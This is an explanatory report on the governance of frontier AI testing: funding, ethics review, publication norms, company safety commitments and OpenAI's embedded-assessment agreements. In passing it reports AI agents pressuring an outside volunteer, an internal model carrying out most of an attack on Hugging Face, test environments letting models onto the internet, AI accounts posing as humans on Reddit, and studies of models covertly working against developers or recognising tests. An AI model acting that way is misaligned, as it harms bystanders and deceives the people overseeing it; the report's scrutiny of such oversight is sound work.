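Developers pay for most testing of their own models, and some hire companies such as Irregular to do more. Government institutes fund their testing from public budgets. Grants matter mainly to non-profit evaluators and university researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Apollo's grant was for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents,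 not for its tests of particular companies' models.

None of the published accounts of the main 2026 incidents describes a grant-funded test. OpenAI ran its own tests, Irregular worked for developers, and AISI is a government body. Even if every funder in the table had imposed a strict containment rule, it probably wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents.

Grants have a wider influence through the tests that researchers build. Coefficient Giving reports that several benchmarks from an earlier funding round were used in pre-deployment testing of frontier models, including Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that the British and American government institutes used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The funder had a contract with the people who wrote the exercises, though not with the companies whose models were tested.

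A funder could use that contract to make the tests safer for everyone who runs them later. It could require authors to supply a sandbox with internet access switched off, a worked solution to each task and instructions stating which systems are out of bounds. It could also bar them from giving fictional companies the names of real ones, as happened in two of Irregular's exercises. A developer could still change these settings, but only deliberately. This seems the most promising way for funders to influence tests they don't pay for.

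### METR and the independence of evaluators

Funders also affect how freely an evaluator can criticise a developer. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold payment. But the free model access that METR used was worth about as much as a project grant from the AI Safety Fund, which planned to award $350,000 to $600,000 per grant.

Donors could have paid for that computing, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts or let METR into its offices. An evaluator that refuses a company's money can therefore still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. This fits METR's admission that worry about future invitations affected some of its drafting.

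Donors also influence what gets studied, because an evaluator that needs grants will tend to choose topics they care about. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics in the 2025 call and warned that it would set a high bar for some others. This is a normal way to run a grant programme, and it does not show that any donor has shaped METR's conclusions, but it could leave unfashionable questions unstudied.

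Funding from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. The AI Safety Fund's original backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models its grantees may test. In 2024 the fund promised that it was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not count against an applicant. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the money at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, took over. The promise may still hold, and Apollo was blunt about the limits of its evidence on Astra after receiving a grant. But the arrangement offers less protection than it did when the fund made the promise.

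A donor can also strengthen an evaluator's negotiating position. It could fund only evaluations that cover the developer's own conduct and whose findings the evaluator can publish without the developer's approval, apart from narrow security redactions. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo could then tell a developer that its grant doesn't allow weaker terms. The developer might choose a more compliant evaluator instead, so the condition would work best if several large donors adopted it together.

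## What do ethics boards, peer review and publication norms catch?

Researchers who face no funder conditions may still need an ethics board's approval before they start and reviewers' approval before they publish. Universities and journals built these checks for experiments on people and for scientific papers, but many tests of frontier models don't involve experiments on people and aren't written up as scientific papers.

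### What an ethics board reviews

An ethics board reviews planned studies to protect the people who take part. American universities usually call theirs an institutional review board, or IRB. The main federal regulation, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research on people that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A board must approve such a study before it begins, unless the study is exempt. American universities generally require approval for other research on people too, according to *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025).

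The American rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by communicating with them or manipulating their surroundings. When one of AISI's agents pressured an open-source volunteer in July 2026, AISI was gathering information about the agent, so the volunteer was a bystander and arguably not a subject. The rule does not bind AISI, a British institute, but a researcher at an American university could make the same argument about the same test. A board might reject that argument once a model starts writing to strangers, but a researcher who expects the agent to stay inside a simulated network has no reason to ask a board.

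The rule also counts work as research only if its purpose is to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Testing can meet this definition, but a developer could argue that it tests a model only to decide whether to release it. Whatever the purpose, the rule does not apply if the developer pays for its own tests and no federal agency is involved.

Computer security researchers ran into this gap before AI evaluators did. In one much-discussed study, a team tested whether it could get flawed code into open-source projects. The team went to its institutional review board only after peer reviewers advised it to, and the board decided the work was not human-subjects research, although people run these projects and have to check the code others submit. The team later withdrew the paper. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* adds that review boards are not typically equipped to judge security research.

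An evaluator can also set up its own board. A Research Assurance board at AISI approved the studies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), as did ethics committees at Oxford and MIT. The studies measured how well AI models could change the political views of people who had agreed to take part. An internal board can review any test, including one with no human subjects, but the evaluator decides which tests it sees.

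### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-documented failure of ethics review in AI testing happened on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI-run accounts to post replies there without telling anyone. The conditions were about as close to deployment as possible, because the replies went to real people who had not agreed to take part. However, this was not pre-deployment testing, because the models were already public.

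The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the treatment, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. In the generic version, the models saw only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. The third version used a model trained by the team on replies that had earned deltas.

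In a secret AI experiment on Reddit, a researcher read every comment before it was posted, to keep out anything harmful or unethical, but still let through comments from accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% claimed a personal, professional or social identity that an AI could not have. The models' instructions for guessing users' characteristics also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

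An ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand and, according to the draft, approved it. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had considered the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding.

The researchers did not tell participants about the experiment while it was running, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They admitted this to the moderators afterwards, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

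According to the moderators' public post, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. They had cited a provision that let groups apply before fully defining each study. The committee's advice was sensible, but it was not binding.

The personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The draft presents this as evidence that AI can be several times more persuasive than people. That may be right, but the team discarded 583 of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted, and those posts may have differed from the rest. The team also profiled strangers without their consent to personalise replies, and the gap between personalised and generic replies is far too small in a sample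 of this size to show whether this helped.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and told the forum's users on 26 April. By then the university had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before an experiment starts. But it declined the moderators' request to advise against publication, writing that the risks were minimal, the insights were important, and the committee had no legal power to stop a paper.

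Outsiders judged the experiment more harshly. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who ranked the experiment among the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect they are arguing with bots. An ethics board that considers the risk to each participant separately can easily miss this kind of damage to a community.

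Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the researchers had decided not to publish. They apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university says they made the decision of their own accord, but public anger and the threat of legal action probably influenced it more than the ethics committee did.

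The moderators had argued that nobody needed to experiment on unwilling people to study AI persuasion. A later study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), partly supports them. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. They didn't know about the persuasion, but they had signed up for the platform and were paid to use it.

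The boards at Yale and Columbia judged this study exempt. The American rule exempts several kinds of low-risk research, including some harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance. The covert persuasion shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. But participants always knew they were talking to an AI, so the study could not show what happens when an AI poses as a human, as it did in the Zurich experiment.

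### A biology trial that went through review

A trial with a more dangerous subject was much more careful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that somebody could misuse. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

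The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use the internet without AI. The other half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Most of the models were already on the market.

Advarra, a company that runs ethics boards for other organisations, approved the plan and every later amendment, which mattered because the plan kept changing. On the second day, for example, the researchers made it easier to move on from the first task because so few people had passed it. The Zurich team made a much more important change without asking anyone.

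Participants gave written consent, and the researchers told them they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. Everyone completed online and in-person biosafety training before the work began.

The main protection for the public was the choice of materials. The bacteria and virus were harmless, and a laboratory had checked the human cells for pathogens. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks biologically separate, so doing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. An agent test can copy this approach by using simulated targets, as AISI did with Astra.

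The trial also blocked e-mail and messaging, and participants could read Reddit but not post there. These restrictions were meant to stop them from getting help, but would also have protected outsiders. The novices had much less freedom to contact strangers online than AISI's agents did a year later.

An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security helped design the trial, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the design. There is no sign that they influenced the findings, but a board with no industry representative would have been better placed to approve a paper about the industry's products.

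The models did not make a significant difference to the main result. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

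As a precaution, the trial used separate tasks and harmless materials, so it could not show whether a novice could complete a whole project. The paper also appeared six months after the last session, by which time the companies had released newer models. Most of that delay probably came from analysis and writing, but a trial like this would still be hard to fit into the three days that Apollo had with Astra.

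Most of these safeguards applied because the trial involved people in a biology laboratory. If the researchers had tested AI agents on a computer network instead of novices in a laboratory, they would probably have needed neither an ethics board nor biosafety training.

### What conference reviewers see

AI researchers publish many of their papers at conferences, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and a mandatory ethics statement in 2020, which made the social consequences of research part of review. Other leading conferences later adopted these measures (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Like the impact sections in grant applications, ethics statements are mainly about what could happen once others use the work.

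The current checklist covers harm during a study, but only to participants. Authors must say whether they described the risks, disclosed them to participants and obtained ethics board approval. *SREGym* (2026), which tests AI agents on repairing failing computer systems, answers "not applicable" because it involved no human subjects. *KaliBench* (2026), which measures how well models use cybersecurity tools, gives the same answer for much the same reason.

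Both answers look correct, and neither paper seems to have put anyone at risk. But a team whose agents had open internet access could truthfully give the same answer. NeurIPS also expects authors to follow its code of ethics, but they can overlook a general duty more easily than a question they must answer.

Authors often don't mention ethics review even when their data come from people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of papers using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Some of the others may have had approval without saying so, or may not have needed it. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a study will avoid ethical problems. The same article describes a paper whose authors had reported ethical approval but retracted the paper after complaints that it had distressed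 the online community they studied.

Reviewers read a paper only after the experiment is over. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A conference committee receives a good paper based on scans of computers across the internet. An ethics board had declined to review the work because it involved no human subjects. One committee member learns that insulin pumps at a local hospital crashed every week at exactly the time of the scans. The committee agrees that the researchers should never have run the scans, but thinks the findings are important enough to publish.

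Rejecting the paper would not help the patients, although it might make the next team more careful. Peer review can therefore prevent harm mainly by deterrence, which works only if researchers know beforehand what reviewers will ask. Reviewers were the first to raise ethics board review with the team that sent flawed code to open-source projects, and by then the board could no longer change anything.

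### Holding results back

Researchers can also limit harm by not publishing everything. The best-known early example in AI is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released larger versions in stages and withheld the full model until that November. The delay gave others time to study the risks. But withholding a model limits harm only until someone else builds a similar one or the model leaks, as LLaMA did.

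A developer can decide for itself whether to withhold its work, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or outsiders can decide, as the board that authorised the biology paper did. A decision by outsiders is more reassuring, because a developer may have commercial reasons to keep something secret or to publish it.

The Reddit moderators wanted the study to go unpublished as a penalty, arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities. The university thought that suppressing useful results would be out of proportion to the harm. The moderators' argument is stronger on deterrence, since an academic who can't publish gets little from an experiment. But the findings remained available even though the final paper was withheld. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after the researchers removed public access to it, and Jaidka and Ahmed could study the comments because the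 moderators had released them.

This penalty affects frontier developers less because they report most of their tests in their own system cards. A conference could reject a paper about Astra, but the model would already be on sale.

### The proposal to make safety claims reproducible

Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford want NeurIPS to use its influence. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. A paper about an ordinary image classifier usually comes with code and data that let others repeat the experiment, but when a developer reports that outside testers found that its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, readers rarely see the test procedure or the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index that gave leading AI companies an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency.

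Their proposal covers papers that argue a powerful general-purpose model is safe enough, is below a danger threshold or has adequate protections. A model counts if training it took more than a certain amount of computing power. The proposal also covers any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous cyberattacks or self-replication, so that authors can't avoid the rule by using a smaller model.

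Authors would list every safety claim and state exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. They would then place the evidence for each claim in one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Who can check the evidence | What the paper may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
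| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside | Background only, not that a model is safe to release |

In the first year, NeurIPS would only add five questions to its checklist. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would examine secret evidence for at most five papers. In the third, NeurIPS would start labelling accepted papers and imposing penalties. An author with a poor justification would have to revise it, and one who claimed secrecy in bad faith would face rejection.

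Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evidence too dangerous to publish can still be shared through the controlled tier, since medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already handle sensitive material in confidence. Their argument is convincing for most tests. For the rest, authors could still publish, but they would have to claim less.

It is doubtful that companies need NeurIPS to legitimise the claims that matter most here. One argument is that laboratories submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that corporate reports lack, and that may be true of some research. But companies also release models on the strength of system cards. The proposal names Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, as an example of influential work from "at or around NeurIPS", but its reference list cites the method as a preprint,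 which needs no peer review.

This makes the related worry, that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference, more serious than the paper acknowledges. The paper argues that a laboratory's refusal to show evidence even in confidence is itself informative. That is true only if someone notices the refusal, and a company that never submits to the conference does not have to refuse publicly.

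Another objection is that a repeatable test may still be a poor guide to real use, since conditions change and models can recognise tests. The paper acknowledges this and proposes requiring each publication to state how its test differs from real use, so that readers can allow for the difference.

The confidential panel could also leak secrets or become too close to the companies. The proposal would limit membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and exclude anyone who had worked with the submitting organisation in the previous five years. These are good rules, but they could leave very few qualified people eligible. AISI's staff would be natural candidates, yet their institute depends on the same companies for access to unreleased models.

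The proposal is about whether a claim is true, so it would not directly protect bystanders. But it would make authors disclose whether they ran a test offline or live and whether they had relaxed the model's refusals. NeurIPS could add a question about who outside the test the model could have reached and what would have stopped it. Researchers would still answer after the experiment, but they would know while planning it that they would have to.

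## What have AI companies promised about testing, and what have they done?

Peer review can't stop a release, so outsiders who want to hold a developer to a standard usually have to rely on what the company has promised. Since 2023 the leading developers have made several rounds of *voluntary commitments*, public promises about their conduct that no law required. In most of these, they promised to test their models. Promises to conduct those tests safely came later, mainly after the incidents of July 2026.

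### The White House and Seoul promises

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. In the first commitment, they promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. They agreed to pay particular attention to dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. The promise covered only models more powerful than the best ones of the time.

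The companies also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, but they did not promise to contain a model during a test. A company could have used a computer with an open internet connection to test whether a model can copy itself without breaking its promise.

Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined them since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system", and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits.

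The Seoul promise on outside testing was weaker. Companies promised to consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide what is appropriate. When AISI reportedly lost access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, neither company had clearly broken the Seoul commitments.

Each company also agreed to publish a *frontier safety framework*, its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The original signatories were supposed to do this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks, so eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one.

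### What the frameworks promise about testing

OpenAI's framework is a typical example. The company tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical", and tests its models against them. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

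METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. The table shows those that bear most on testing.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |
| Conditions for halting a planned release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
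| Protecting the model's weights | 11 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |

Cohere, Nvidia and xAI promised neither a testing schedule nor an effort to draw out a model's full abilities. The companies' wording also varies in strength. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

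None of the nine elements covers containing a model during a test. Seven companies promised to measure the most a model can do, but keeping that promise without a similar one on containment can put more outsiders at risk.

OpenAI's rule for Critical models comes closest to a promise of safe testing, but a company normally learns that a model is Critical by testing it. The company would therefore apply the strictest protections only after the first dangerous test, unless it had predicted the result and prepared for it.

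### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord's commitments are voluntary.

On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for putting them into practice, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

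Awkwardly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The standards could become the first joint promise on safe testing if they cover sandboxes, live monitoring and decisions to stop a run. For now, the most detailed promises on those subjects are the testing rules that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separately after the July incidents.

### How researchers score the companies

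In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

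A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned points. The company may have excellent security without disclosing it, and keeping some details secret is sensible. High scores can also mislead, because a company can describe a procedure well but follow it badly.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. In the December 2025 edition, no company did better than a C+. The panel uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which can include information they have not published elsewhere.

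In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about whether outsiders had tested a particular model before its release. It said it had worked with the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

Pattern Labs is now called Irregular, and its test environments let several companies' models onto the internet in 2026. OpenAI's answer was useful evidence that outside testing took place, but the graders could not tell from it whether the testers had checked their sandboxes.

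METR's comparison covers only what the frameworks contain, so a company gets credit for a promise even if it doesn't keep it. METR also proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has an interest in their success, although its counts are easy to check against the published policies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that better scoring of public documents would not solve this. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold in other conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the missing details are legitimately confidential. The paper therefore proposes audits in which independent experts see private information, interview staff and examine how the company makes decisions, then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

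Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which is the highest that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can assess mainly a particular system. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

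Staff of METR, Apollo and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce contributed to the paper, and these organisations could expect more work if companies adopted its proposals. But the Hugging Face attack supports the paper's argument. In June, on-call staff advised letting a run continue. No system card or framework would have revealed that advice, which mattered more than most of what researchers score.

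### Late reports, shorter tests and looser frameworks

Outsiders can see some departures for themselves. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions before deployment since the launch of GPT-4. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o after its text version was already public. OpenAI doesn't claim that every outside test came before release, so its general statement isn't quite false, but a reader could easily take it to mean that.

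Sometimes a company publishes its report late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive said that the company considered the release experimental (Zeff, 2025, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*). Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

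Both explanations depend on a label the company chose. People could use GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regardless of the label. A developer can easily avoid a promise that applies only to "frontier" models or "full" releases if it also defines those words.

Companies have also given testers less time. Criddle (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a fair explanation for routine tests, but automation is less helpful to an outside team that has to learn how a new model behaves. The White House and Seoul commitments set no minimum length for a test, so a company can cut the time without breaking them.

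A company can also change its promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

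Kaplan's reasoning may be correct, and Anthropic was open about the change, but a promise that a company can withdraw under competitive pressure gives outsiders little protection in the situation they worry about most. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company's business, and competition is the most likely reason that it would.

### Sam Altman's pledge and the November agreements

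The clearest current test of the companies' promises concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Apollo argues, as METR did in January 2025, that testing only the final version comes too late. It cites the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also learn little from such tests about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to alarming behaviour.

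Anthropic was the first to promise that independent evaluators could work inside the company with an employee's access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI gave more detail in a document with four areas for assessment and seven principles (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI wants assessors to examine its *safety cases*, structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. They would ask whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions. METR's agreed scope after the Hugging Face attack had excluded such questions.

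The document also invites authorised tests of how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls in realistic conditions. Its principles would give a laboratory time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and would let it ask for redactions. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that somebody could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored a rule, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

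Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might have little effect. Evaluators could lack the access or resources they need, or companies could give the evaluators' findings little weight when making decisions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

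| Assessor | What it will examine | Agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its own researchers and software; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
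| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their full reasoning |

The agreements give outsiders more access than they usually had. Apollo expected to see how OpenAI trained its models, and METR can search the records of a training run for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Brundage and colleagues ask for this kind of access, which OpenAI had no legal duty to offer.

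But these terms clearly give the organisations less access than an employee has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the limits. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the messaging service staff use at work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

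These limits matter because employees can tell an assessor where to look. Someone reading OpenAI's internal messages in June might have come across the agents' message board and the advice to let the run continue. An assessor with a fixed list of records would have to know these existed before asking for them.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the current access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

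The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed another sign of retreat in how OpenAI described the agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the Accord but clearly do not meet the pledge. He is still glad they exist.

Independence is also a concern, and it varies among the four organisations. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make training safer, but the public can't rely on it as an audit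 when its main audience is OpenAI.

### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

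Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was also internal. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo's terms are better in one respect, since OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored an alarm, and no record of it survived. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

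Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Apollo needed that right within three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training".

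OpenAI disputes this. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called the statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also said he was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Chen's reply leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, so it is too early to call the agreement broken. But Apollo set out to examine four questions:

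- whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control
- whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour
- whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff used the models
- whether the models' reasoning would reveal it

Access to one part of one model's training could help answer the first question, but it would provide almost no evidence about how staff use the models. Faisal reports that, in a memo, Nightingale similarly called this access insufficient for Apollo's assessment.

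The dispute also shows why evaluators' right to speak matters, since without it the public would have known only what OpenAI announced in November. Chen's complaint suggests that the company dislikes such publicity, which may deter evaluators that hope to be invited back from speaking out.

### Three dismissed researchers

Outside assessors also depend on employees willing to help them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

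OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. After they disputed this in a letter published on 8 October, the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In an internal memo, the company denied firing them for raising concerns. It also told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not name the policies involved.

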